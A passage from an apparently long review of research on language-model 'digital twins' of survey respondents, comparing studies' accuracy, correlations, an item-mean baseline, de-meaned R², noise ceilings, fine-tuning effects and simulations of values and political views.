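Changing the technical setup made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. They also tried Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, which did worse than GPT-4.1. The highest average correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. A summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full record.

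Correlations were higher for cognitive skills, personality and people's interactions with technology, and lower for politics and questions with a socially desirable answer. In one substudy, the correlation for a measure of how strongly people feel they lack control reached 0.555.

*Science Advances* published the mega-study in 2026. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* reproduces a summary from the journal's publisher, which gives the same 19 studies, 164 outcomes and 1,784 participants and again describes the correlations as modest.

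### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues described five patterns in the errors. These findings are exploratory, because they had preregistered the outcomes and the main performance measures but not the patterns. Park and colleagues later checked for the same five patterns in their own simulations and got partly different results.

**Insufficient individuation.** The twins were too much like the base model and one another. Their answers varied less than human answers (under-dispersion) for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and clearly so for 140. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full-record twin was on average 0.175 from the model without personal data and 0.252 from its human. Some of the distance from the human reflects random variation in human answers, which no prediction could match. Even so, Park and colleagues found the opposite with their full profiles, which agreed with the person on 73% of survey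 items and with the model's generic answer on 64%. Their demographic simulations agreed with the person on 61% and with the generic answer on 75%.

**Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were even closer to those of simulations given only the 14 demographic facts, at an average distance of 0.132. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics despite having much more information. They give an example of how the twins can still achieve a better correlation. If two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, a demographic simulation may predict 3 for both, while the full-record twins may predict 3 and 5. Each prediction misses by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

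Park and colleagues found heavy stereotyping when the profile was a self-written paragraph. With both the interview and the survey answers, the simulation matched the person 3.6 points more often than it matched the demographic prediction. With either source alone, it still matched the demographic prediction slightly more often.

**Representation bias.** The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues found this by training a separate model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics, then varying one characteristic at a time. They report the result as curves, not as a single number.

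The simulations may not be the only cause of gaps in accuracy between groups. In the data from Park and colleagues, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points when the simulations used demographics and 2.7 when they used the full profile. The same groups differed by 3.5 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers. People without a high school diploma and those with very low incomes were the hardest to predict, and their answers also changed most over two weeks. A measure that doesn't adjust for this will show a bias against them even if the simulation treats everyone alike.

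**Ideological biases.** Peng and colleagues found that twins were more likely than the people they copied to believe that people are fair and trustworthy. They were also more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, more accepting of hiring algorithms, and less bothered by targeted advertising. These comparisons come from separate studies, so there is no overall measure of the bias. Park and colleagues found almost no left-right lean in their full-profile simulations, which leaned 0.01 standard deviations toward conservative answers. Most of their simulations viewed other people more favorably than the participants did, but the interview-only version was slightly more distrustful.

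**Hyper-rationality.** The twins knew more and reasoned better than the people they copied. They tended to answer factual questions about marketplace fees perfectly, which their humans did not. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a similar but worse one appears beside it. The twins showed a strong tendency to stick with a preselected option in a classic experiment but none in a new version of it, probably because the model had read about the classic one. Validation that relies on famous experiments is therefore risky, because a twin can pass by recalling the published result.

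The economic games support the same conclusion, since none of the richer profiles reliably brought simulated players closer to real ones on the measure of money-maximizing choices. Of the distortions, the two teams' evidence agrees most on hyper-rationality.

### Surveys that already exist

Interviewing people for two hours is expensive, and most companies and institutes already hold years of survey answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether such data are good enough to simulate individuals, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has questioned the same households for 41 years. They built simulated twins of 500 people, withheld 183 questions, and tried 60 combinations of model, amount of data, format and reasoning mode, producing over 2.1 million answers.

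The best accuracy was 78.8% on the mega-study's closeness measure, and the best average correlation across people was 0.590. Both came from versions that gave the model each person's complete record as raw questions and answers and let it reason before answering. Reasoning improved the correlation but not the accuracy.

A correlation of 0.590 is three times the figure in the mega-study, although both teams calculated it across people for each question. The questions probably explain much of the difference. The German twins predicted answers within a panel that covers work, family, household and time use, where a person's other answers often bear directly on the hidden one. Peng and colleagues asked about things that the original 500 questions had barely covered. Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that useful twins no longer require specially collected data. Their results support this for questions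 that resemble the existing ones, but the panel is only a stand-in for the customer records that a company would use.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by having models predict people's later survey answers from their earlier ones. They used the LISS panel, a survey of Dutch households, and built each profile only from answers given before 2023. For each of two prediction tasks, they sampled 500 people and compared four kinds of profile in GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

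On the panel's recurring questions, GPT 5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of answers without personal information, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of the person's past answers plus the most relevant original ones. The best result from any model was 53.6%. All the personal data therefore raised the share of exact matches by five or six percentage points.

The same profiles improved the distribution of answers much more. GPT 5.4's distance from the real distribution, where 0 means identical, fell from 0.530 without personal data to 0.306 with the best profile. The personas were closest to the human distributions on family, politics and values, and religion, and further off on leisure, social life and personality. They did best on questions that most people answer alike and on respondents with common patterns of answers. Respondents with rare patterns were the hardest to simulate,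 which is a problem if the simulations are meant to represent what is distinctive about them.

Jia and colleagues also sorted the real respondents into clusters of similar people, did the same with the simulated ones, and compared the two groupings. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical groupings. On the recurring questions, 11 of the 12 combinations of profile and model scored 0.011 or less, and the best scored 0.133. The simulated population had roughly the right answers to each question, but its members were grouped differently from the real people.

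The study recommends using personas to design and pretest surveys, with human data as a check. That seems a fair reading of the results. But the study does not report how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a better simulation could remove.

### Private transcripts and overlapping questions

Peng and colleagues object that the interview transcripts behind the most favorable results are not public, which makes it hard to judge how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If the interviewer had already asked whether someone owns their home, a correct answer to the same survey question would show only that the model can find information in a text.

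Park and colleagues have since answered much of this objection. They found the 27 items they removed by comparing all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, first with a language model and then by hand. One item asked whether the person's mother had worked for pay, almost word for word as in the interview, and another asked for the person's star sign, which follows from their birthday. As a further check, a human coder reviewed 500 pairs and found one overlap the model had missed.

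Removing near-identical questions still leaves some answers in the transcripts, because people mention things in passing. For 200 participants, the researchers therefore had a model label the answers that the transcript stated or clearly implied. On the remaining items, the interview simulation was five points more accurate than the demographic one, compared with the headline nine points. This suggests that the interview improves predictions even when it doesn't contain the answer, though the result depends on how reliably the model judged what a transcript implied.

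The worry about training data applies to both research teams, since the General Social Survey is decades old and its results are widely available online. Having seen those results in training could help a model guess what Americans typically say. But it doesn't easily explain why the interview improves predictions, because the same model did worse without the interview.

Park and colleagues have released their code and overall results, and academics can apply for the participants' survey answers and the simulations' answers. The interview transcripts stay private, mainly because two hours of someone's life story is hard to anonymize, so outsiders can check the scoring but cannot rebuild the interview-based simulations. This limit matters more because several of the researchers have a stake in simulation companies founded before the paper's latest revision. An independent team could settle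 whether the results hold by repeating the study with its own participants.

### Nearly as good as retesting, or barely related

Coverage of the two studies has left the public with opposite impressions. Stanford HAI publicized the interview study in *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), while Gupta (2026) reported on the mega-study for *Science News* in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

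Differences in data and models cannot fully explain the gap between reported results. Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study drew on the same pool of people and used the same kind of records. In the first, the twins matched people's answers 88% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again. In the second, the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers averaged 0.20. The second test's hidden questions were harder, but accuracy was nearly the same, at about 0.72 in the first test and 0.75 in the second.

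The same puzzle appears in the interview study. Within each person, the five personality scores have an average correlation of 0.83 with the interview simulation's scores and 0.95 with the person's own retest. Across people, trait by trait, the correlations are 0.56 and 0.86. In the economic games, the simulation's correlation is 0.48 within each person and 0.11 across people. In each case, a simulation can get much of the higher score by reproducing how people in general answer.

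## The average answer and the person's own answer

Giving everyone the average answer predicts individuals' answers surprisingly well, because most answers are fairly close to the average. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy of simulated respondents comes from this. They re-scored simulations from four earlier studies, including Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study, and separated how well they predicted the average answer from how well they predicted each person's difference from it.

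### A high score without personal information

Suppose three people answer two items on a scale from 0 to 100. One predictor gives everyone the item mean, which is 70 for item 1 and 30 for item 2. Another predictor is 15 points too high on every answer.

| | Item 1: answer | Item mean | 15 too high | Item 2: answer | Item mean | 15 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80 | 70 | 95 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
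| Person 2 | 70 | 70 | 85 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Person 3 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 40 | 30 | 55 |

The item-mean predictor makes the same predictions for all three people, yet its accuracy is 93.3%. On each item, it misses their answers by 10, 0 and 10 points, or 6.7 on average. Across all six answers, its predictions correlate with the real ones at 0.93, because everyone gives a higher answer to item 1 than to item 2.

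The other predictor scores only 85%, but it ranks the three people correctly on both items, and subtracting 15 from each of its predictions would make them all exactly right. The predictor that has no information about any of the three people still gets the higher accuracy score.

Ahn and colleagues use the first predictor, which they call the item-mean baseline, as a benchmark. They divide the participants into five groups and predict each group's answers from the averages of the other four, so a person's own answer never enters the prediction for that person. A simulation that receives hundreds of facts about someone ought to predict that person's answers more accurately than this baseline.

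### Subtracting the average

Their analysis begins by splitting each answer in two:

answer = item mean + deviation

Person 1's deviations are +10 on item 1 and −10 on item 2. The item-mean baseline gets the first part right and predicts a deviation of zero for everybody. To score only the second part, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the answers and the predictions, then square the correlation between the two sets of deviations, pooled over every pair of person and item:

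de-meaned R² = [corr(answer − human item mean, prediction − human item mean)]²

The result runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the predictor that is 15 points too high scores 1, because its deviations rise and fall exactly with the real ones. The item-mean predictor gets no credit, because its deviations never vary.

De-meaned R² can still penalize errors about the average. If a predictor were 15 points too high on item 1 and 15 points too low on item 2, it would order everyone correctly but score only 0.23. Subtracting the predictor's own item means from its predictions would raise the score to 1. In the mega-study, this correction raises the best simulation's score only from 4.44% to 5.70%, so the penalty isn't the main reason the scores are low.

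| Dataset and simulation | Simulation's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study: GPT-4.1 with full records | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500: GPT-4.1-mini with full records | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| American National Election Studies: GPT-3 with short backstories | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210: fine-tuned Socrates model on new studies | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

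The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The baseline does better in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The highest de-meaned R², in the election survey, is based on four items. Of these, GPT-3 did fairly well on party identification (18.75%) and ideology (21.42%) but had almost no success on patriotism (0.05%).

The simulations contain some information about individuals, but not much. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study predictions to other participants 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036%, compared with 4.44% for the correct pairing.

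The baseline also explains why correlations across items look so high. For each mega-study participant, Ahn and colleagues correlated the simulation's answers with the person's own and got 0.350 on average. The average answers of everyone else correlated with the person's answers at 0.415.

### Three levels of fidelity

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels of simulation fidelity. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each item to match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions to have the same spread and shape around that average as the human answers. Individual fidelity further requires each person's predicted deviation from the average to match their actual deviation.

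On item 1 in the example, predictions of 70, 70 and 70 reach only the first level. Predictions of 60, 70 and 80 reach the second, but give persons 1 and 3 each other's answers. Reaching the third level requires predicting 80, 70 and 60.

The simulations in the four datasets reach the first level only roughly. In the mega-study, the simulated and human item means correlate at 0.77. The simulations also mostly miss the second level. The spread of simulated answers is typically 63% of the human spread in the mega-study, 58% in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in SocSci210, but 99% in the election survey.

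*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares how 31 models answer one item from a Lithuanian questionnaire, "I don't like changes", on a scale from 1 to 5. One model chose 2 in 552 of its 560 attempts, whoever it was simulating. You couldn't tell this from the average if it happened to match the real one. Gemini 3 Flash varied its answers from person to person more than the real people did, but for a woman who had answered 3, it answered 5 twelve times and 4 eight times. Neither a correct average nor a wide spread shows that a model gives each person's own answer.

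A simulated sample can match the distribution of answers to every question and still contain people who are not believable. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) treats each respondent as a point defined by answers to 100 questions. It measures the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one, takes the 95th percentile of those distances, and divides it by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A result of 1 means the simulated sample covers real people as well as another human sample would.

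Six language models, given only demographic attributes and a few of the simulated respondent's earlier answers, scored 1.20 to 1.28 on the US part of the World Values Survey, where lower is better. A crude generator that draws each answer independently from the human distribution scored 1.16, although its respondents are random mixtures of many people's answers. Correcting the models' answer distributions item by item brought their scores slightly below the crude generator's. Some settings, such as more reasoning or a stronger model, brought language models level with the crude generator. A statistical model that also reproduces how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04, better than any language model in any setting Kumagae and Kaneko tried. Because these simulations are of demographic types, the result concerns how realistic the sample is, not whether a twin matches its target person.

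### Separating a person's views from noise

A deviation mixes a person's settled view with passing influences such as mood or a careless reading, and no simulation can be expected to predict the passing part. Ahn and colleagues therefore split it again, and then split the lasting part:

deviation = stable signal + noise

stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

The stable signal is the part of a person's answers that would stay the same if they answered again. The person signal is the stable part of their average deviation across all items, and the person-by-item signal is whatever else is stable in their answer to a particular item.

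Ruth, the invented participant who buys juice pouches for her grandson, rates from 0 to 100 how likely she is to buy various products. The average answer for the pouches is 30, and Ruth says 85. She is careful with money, and her answers are about 5 points below average across products, which is her person signal. Her grandson's visits add 52 points for the pouches, which is her person-by-item signal. The remaining 8 points are noise, perhaps because he was there that morning. So 30 − 5 + 52 + 8 = 85. A profile that describes Ruth as thrifty would help predict the −5 but not the 52.

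Nobody can read these parts off a single answer. But if the same people answer the same items twice, the variation that repeats can be told from the variation that doesn't. Provided the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, only the stable part makes the first and second deviations rise and fall together. The correlation between them then equals the stable share of the variance (the average squared size of the deviations):

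correlation between first and second deviations = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

Twin-2K-500 has such repeated answers to 49 suitable items, given a median of about four weeks apart. The correlation is 0.612, so stable signal makes up 61.2% of the variance in deviations and noise makes up the other 38.8%. Even a perfect simulation could not predict the noise, so the highest possible de-meaned R² is 61.2%. The actual twins reach 5.28%, about 9% of that maximum.

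The same logic separates the two kinds of stable signal. If someone's average answer is higher than other people's on both occasions, that difference is person signal. Any difference on a particular item that repeats after subtracting the person's average is person-by-item signal. Of the 61.2 percentage points, 6.4 are person signal and 54.8 are person-by-item signal, about 8.5 times as much. On the 0–100 scale, the standard deviations are about 7 points for the person signal, 19 for the person-by-item signal and 16 for noise.

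General traits, as well as quirks, can contribute to the 54.8 points of person-by-item signal. The 49 items cover unrelated subjects, so a person has little reason to answer high on all of them. Conservatism, for example, raises someone's support for one policy and lowers it for another, and that pattern counts as person-by-item signal. In the three-person example, everybody's average deviation is zero, yet a single trait could explain why person 1 is high on item 1 and low on item 2. A good general description of a person could in principle predict a fair amount of this signal, which makes the simulations' failure to do so more striking.

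### How much the simulations recover

The twins recover about 10% of the stable person-by-item signal in Twin-2K-500. A person's own earlier answer to the same item, which the model never received, recovers 58%. That figure is below 100% because the earlier answer is itself noisy. On the smaller person signal, the twins recover 32% and the earlier answer recovers 88%.

The 10% is an average over very different questions. In ten, participants say how much they support various policies, in another ten they estimate how much the public supports the same policies, and 29 are about other things.

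| Question set | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by the twins | Recovered by an earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Other items | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

*Percentage points of the variance in deviations within each set.*

For people's own policy views, the twins recover roughly a quarter of the available signal. On the other items they recover almost none, though people's answers there are also quite stable. Most of those 29 items come from experiments in which each participant saw only one version of a question. A person's politics and demographics help predict their view of a policy, but it is less clear what in a profile would predict their reaction to an unusual scenario. The twins would have scored considerably better on a test with more policy questions.

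### Richer profiles, other models and a simple formula

An obvious remedy is to give the model more information about the person. The mega-study allows a direct test because it gave the same model several kinds of profile.

| Profile given to GPT-4.1 | De-meaned R² | Person-by-item signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.21 |
| Demographics | 2.19% | 3.11 |
| Summary of the person's record | 2.50% | 2.46 |
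| Full record | 4.44% | 4.31 |

The last column is again in percentage points of the variance in deviations, but comes from a separate calculation. The full record has twice the de-meaned R² of the demographic profile, but demographic facts alone account for nearly three quarters of the person-by-item signal that the full record recovers. Ahn and colleagues estimate that about 47.8 points of this signal were available, in which case the full record recovers 9% of it.

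No other model beat GPT-4.1's best result. With full records, GPT-5 scored 2.19%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.14% and DeepSeek 3.44%. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4.1, which scored 4.44% with randomness set to zero, while the others ran at their default settings. At its own default, GPT-4.1 scored 3.05%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how later ones would do with the same records.

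Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a standard method that predicts an answer as a weighted sum of the facts in a record and keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting. For each item, it learned the weights from some participants' answers and predicted the deviations of the others. It scored 9.00% in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores. The regression had an advantage because the language models were given nobody's answers to the item. Even so, the records contain more usable information about these people than the models extracted.

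The regression's 15.35% is also far below the 61.2% ceiling. Either a simple weighted sum cannot capture much of the remaining signal, or the records do not contain it.

### Training that restores the spread but loses the person

Fine-tuning on human answers seems a natural way to make simulations more human. Two of the four datasets include the same model before and after this training.

| | Spread relative to humans | Correlation between simulated and human item means | Person-by-item signal recovered |
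|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, before | 0.63 | 0.77 | 4.31 |
| Mega-study, after | 0.93 | 0.59 | 1.71 |
| Twin-2K-500, before | 0.58 | 0.70 | 5.67 |
| Twin-2K-500, after | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

In both cases, the answers became more varied but matched individuals less closely. A researcher who checked only the spread would have concluded that the training worked. The added variation mostly did not match how people actually differed, as when a model predicts 60, 70 and 80 for three people who answered 80, 70 and 60.

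These two models are not strong evidence against fine-tuning in general. Peng and colleagues reported that their model followed instructions less well after fine-tuning. With randomness set to zero, its average answers were off by 20.3 points, compared with 8.6 before fine-tuning. Two other versions of the same fine-tuned model were off by about 10, so something specific probably went wrong. But those versions also had a lower de-meaned R² (1.61% and 1.85%) than the untuned model at its default setting (3.05%).

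SocSci210 provides a cleaner test because Kolluri and colleagues trained their models on 170 studies and set aside 40. The version trained to reproduce participants' actual answers has a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the training studies and 0.73% on new ones. An untuned GPT-4o-mini scores 1.50% and 1.77%. The correlation between the trained model's item means and the human ones also drops, from 0.905 on the training studies to 0.496 on the new ones. Little of what the model learned about the training questions carried over to new ones.

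### Why the twin studies seemed to disagree

The difference between predicting a person's answers accurately and predicting how they deviate from the average explains most of the puzzle about the digital twins. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the accuracy test from Twin-2K-500, the twins reached 89.0% of test-retest accuracy. Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone, which uses no personal information, reached 92.6%.

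The mega-study instead used the correlation across people, which a model cannot raise by predicting the same average for everyone. The twins' correlation averaged 0.197, compared with 0.61 between people's answers and their own earlier answers in Twin-2K-500. Ahn and colleagues cite similar results from other studies that use this measure, with a median of 0.028 in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* and averages of 0.08 to 0.29 in a study of people matched with simulated versions of themselves.

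The twins in both studies gave answers close to the average answer, which is close to what most individuals say, but they distinguished individuals poorly. The headlines differed mainly because the studies used different scores.

The same problem occurs when models work from people's writing instead of their survey answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can infer a person's answers to a personality questionnaire from texts that person wrote. Many of the models had low average errors, but their predictions stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits.

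### The interview study does beat the baseline

Ahn and colleagues note that none of the six papers they classed as testing individual predictions compared its simulation with an item-mean baseline, which predicts each question's average answer for everyone. One of the six was the first version of the interview study by Park and colleagues. The revised version includes the equivalent baseline for questions with fixed categories, which predicts the sample's most common answer for everyone. The simulation that uses both interview and survey answers beats this baseline by 13.5 points.

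The result also holds on scores that ignore the average answer. For ordered items, Park and colleagues estimated a correlation across people of 0.64 between simulated and real answers, compared with 0.76 between people's two sets of answers. For yes/no items, the figures were 0.76 and 0.88. These are latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the opinions behind the answer categories are related. They tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, so they cannot be compared directly with the mega-study's 0.197.

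For 200 participants, the model also stated a probability for each possible answer. The Brier skill score measures how much such forecasts improve on giving everybody the sample's actual distribution of answers, with 0 for no improvement and 1 for perfect forecasts. Knowing only the item means, even perfectly, would therefore score no higher than 0. Simulations given demographics scored 0.03, those given the interview 0.21, and those given both the interview and survey answers 0.28.

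The label "item-mean surrogate" therefore doesn't fit every simulation. The results most likely differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion, politics and family, which a two-hour life story and a set of related survey answers cover well. Many items in the mega-study and Twin-2K-500 ask for reactions to products, scenarios or experiments that no profile mentions. The interview study also used a much newer model, though the study's advantage over demographics had barely changed since GPT-4o.

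### What fine-tuning added in the interview study

In the interview study, fine-tuning raised the open-weight model's exact-match rate by 6.2 percentage points, to 75.2%. Other participants' answers to the same questions could have taught the model the typical answer to each question, or which facts about a person predict their answer. Only the second would make it better at distinguishing people.

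Park and colleagues fine-tuned one model on demographics alone. It also saw everyone else's answers, but it reached only 62.2%, which is 2.9 points above guessing the most common answer and 13 points below the model with full profiles. Typical answers thus account for most of the final 75.2%, but the last 13 points or so depend on the interviews and surveys.

Learning the typical answers could still explain much of the 6.2-point gain. The untuned model may already have ranked people well but misjudged how the average American uses a scale, like the predictor in the first example with its constant error of 15 points. Correcting that mistake would raise the number of exact matches without adding any information about individuals. The gain was largest on ordered items, at 8.2 points, compared with 3.6 on yes/no items. That fits with some of the gain coming from choosing the right point on a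 scale, although ordered items may also leave more room for improvement.

The improvement in the economic games seems to be almost entirely this kind of correction. The model fine-tuned on demographics alone gave every participant the same answer in each game, yet its average error was 0.25, almost as low as the 0.24 with full profiles.

One could measure how much of the survey gain concerns individuals by correlating predictions with answers across people, separately for each item, before and after the training. Exact matches cannot separate better prediction of individual differences from better prediction of the average answer. Standard de-meaned R² would not fully separate them either, since correcting item means can raise it.

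### How far the argument reaches

Ahn and colleagues included only items with ordered answers and a fixed range, because other answers do not fit on a scale from 0 to 100. This excluded categories such as religious denomination, open-ended numbers and questions with a correct answer, leaving 133 mega-study items, 49 of the 126 in Twin-2K-500 and only 4 in the election survey. Facts about people's lives are often categories, and the interview study suggests that simulations predict such facts relatively well. The choice of ordered items also affects the results. In Twin-2K-500, de-meaned R² is 14.30% on items with five-point scales, which include people's own policy views, and 0.94% on items that run from 0 to 100, which include their estimates of public opinion.

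The estimate of noise depends on a single dataset with repeated answers. Participants in the mega-study answered only once, so Ahn and colleagues assumed that the same share of variance, 61.2%, was stable. If only 30% were stable, the twins' 4.31 points would be about a quarter of the available person-by-item signal instead of 9%. The simulations would then look better, but their correlations would still be low and the baseline would still outperform them.

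People may also remember their earlier answers, which would make their opinions look more stable than they are. Park and colleagues found signs of this when they retested participants after two weeks. The two sets of answers agreed more closely than expected from long-term studies of the same questions. An interval of about four weeks should reduce the effect but probably not remove it.

The item-mean baseline needs other people's answers to the same question. That makes it a good check on a simulation's score but often useless as a replacement for the simulation, since companies want twins largely for questions nobody has answered yet. Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their comparison for this reason. When a question has been asked before, the answers are easy to get. Park and colleagues found that the most common answers in the public 2022 General Social Survey matched 56.3%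 of their participants' answers, against 57.2% for the most common answers in their own sample. For a new question, a simulation that does no better than the item mean may still be a useful estimate of that mean, but it isn't evidence about a particular person.

The hardest question is why the simulations miss so much. The profiles may lack the relevant facts, or the models may fail to use the facts they have. Ahn and colleagues say that their analysis cannot distinguish the two. Deng and colleagues favor the second explanation, arguing that the way a profile represents and applies information matters, not the amount. Their finding that seven well-chosen answers beat a full survey history supports this for purchases, as does the ridge regression, which made better use of the same records.

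But some facts, like those about Ruth's grandson, aren't in the record, so using the record better won't recover them. Better training on how traits affect answers could help when models fail to use the information they have, without anyone asking the target person more questions. When the information is missing, somebody has to ask Ruth about juice, and then the simulation has saved little work.

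## Individual values, political opinions and personality

People treat their religion, politics and temperament as part of who they are, so a digital twin's mistake about these matters more than a mistake about their taste in juice. One might also expect a few of a person's answers on these subjects to predict the rest. Researchers have tested how well they do, mostly one subject at a time.

### Values

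The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about religion, morality, politics and trust. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned 253 of its questions into first-person statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". The dataset, IndieValueCatalog, covers about 93,000 respondents, with around 240 statements each. A model reads up to 200 of one person's statements, then predicts that person's answers to 39 other questions, three on each of 13 subjects. The team ran this test on 800 people, with three different sets of hidden questions.

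In the coarse version of the test, the model gives only the direction of an answer, such as secure or insecure, and in the fine version it gives the exact answer, such as very secure or quite secure. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the comparisons between methods are still useful.

| Source of the predictions | Direction correct | Exact answer correct |
|---|---|---|
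| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

GPT-4o, given 200 statements from a person, did slightly worse than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. It did much worse than the rule on exact answers, and it did better with demographic facts alone than with the statements.

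The statements did contain useful information, though. A simple method finds the respondents who share the most statements with the target person and predicts their most common answer. It beat the worldwide answer by about nine points on direction and eleven on exact answers. So for values, at least part of the failure comes from how models use a profile rather than from what the profile leaves out. Fine-tuning a small model fixed much of this, but both fine-tuning and the simple method needed other people's answers to the same questions.

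Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, tried to improve the profile instead. They used 14 copies of a language model to summarize the answers of each of 480 respondents from 12 countries. Each copy was instructed to act as a sociologist for one subject area, and the 14 summaries together became the person's profile. When simulations with these profiles filled in the same questionnaire, 90.8% of their answers fell in the right range.

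That figure mostly measures whether the model can retrieve answers from a summary. In a harder test, the researchers removed everything about one topic from the profile and then asked about that topic. Accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for a profile made of Jiang-style statements. Wang and colleagues did not compare this with the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer, so it is unclear how much of the 57.4% reflects information about the individual.

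Summarizing also lost information from the survey. Even with the full profile, the simulation got only 78.5% of answers on economic values right, compared with 98.1% on religion. A summary can easily convey that someone is a believer, but it tends to blur where they stand between rewarding effort and reducing inequality.

Newer models still gain little from demographic facts when predicting a person's values. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. Across items, GPT-5.1's answers correlated with each person's own at 0.613 when it had a demographic profile and 0.584 when it had none. The profile also tended to pull the answers toward those typical of the person's demographic group.

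### What a value profile keeps

If 200 statements are hard for a model to use, a short description of the person's values might work better. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests this on people's ratings of opinions, offensive comments, chatbot replies and moral judgments. One model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a paragraph about the values that might explain them. The team trained another model to predict the person's other ratings from that paragraph.

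The researchers measured how much a description reduces the model's prediction error (its loss) compared with a model trained without any information about the rater:

information = loss without the description − loss with it

Conveying the average rating doesn't improve a paragraph's score on this measure, because the comparison model has already learned that average. In an invented example, the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with their actual ratings and 0.93 with the paragraph. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.10 and the paragraph reduces it by 0.07, so the paragraph keeps 70% of the information. In all four large datasets, the best paragraphs kept more than 70%.

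As the example shows, a profile can keep 70% of the information in someone's ratings and still leave most of their answers uncertain. The percentage measures how well the profile summarizes the ratings, not how well anyone knows the person.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups, with one paragraph per group. Two groups kept 60% of the information in the ratings of chatbot replies and 51% in the opinion survey. With eight groups, predictions in these two datasets were about as good as when everyone had their own paragraph. The two groups for chatbot replies differed mainly in how easily people took offense, and the opinion groups split largely into liberals and conservatives.

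In these datasets, the personal profile mostly captured which broad type a person belonged to. Grouping people into types kept a smaller share of the information for hate speech and moral judgments. Either people differ on these topics in more ways than a few types can cover, or the method failed to find the right types.

A paragraph describing someone's values probably leaves out the ratings that fit no general principle, and it may explain others wrongly. Someone who rates a joke about religion as acceptable might care about free speech or might dislike religion, and the rating alone doesn't show which. The researchers suggest letting people correct their own profiles, which would help with wrong explanations but not with opinions that have no principle behind them.

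A successor from November 2026, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compresses people further, into scores for 19 values such as security or achievement. The scores come from 959 Americans, who rated how similar they were to 57 described people. Each score averages about three ratings and is measured relative to the person's average across all their ratings. This removes any general tendency to give high ratings, which may be a habit of using the scale but may also be a real difference between people. Many of the profiles were so similar that the researchers chose the 152 most different ones for their tests.

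### Political opinions

Policy views should be easier to simulate, since party and ideology predict many of them. The digital twins in Twin-2K-500 captured far more of the individual differences in people's own policy views than in their answers to other items.

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) used the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a US survey with more than 17,000 respondents. Models received a respondent's demographics and political leanings and predicted that person's position on 30 policies on subjects such as abortion, guns, immigration and trade. The paper is an unfinished draft from January 2026. The abstract mentions 18 models, but the tables list about 30.

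The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, predicted 72.1% of the answers correctly. GPT-5 mini, which is much newer, got 70.5%, and the weakest model got 60.5%. The authors also report how many errors each model avoids compared with always predicting the majority opinion:

reduction in error = (baseline errors − model errors) / baseline errors

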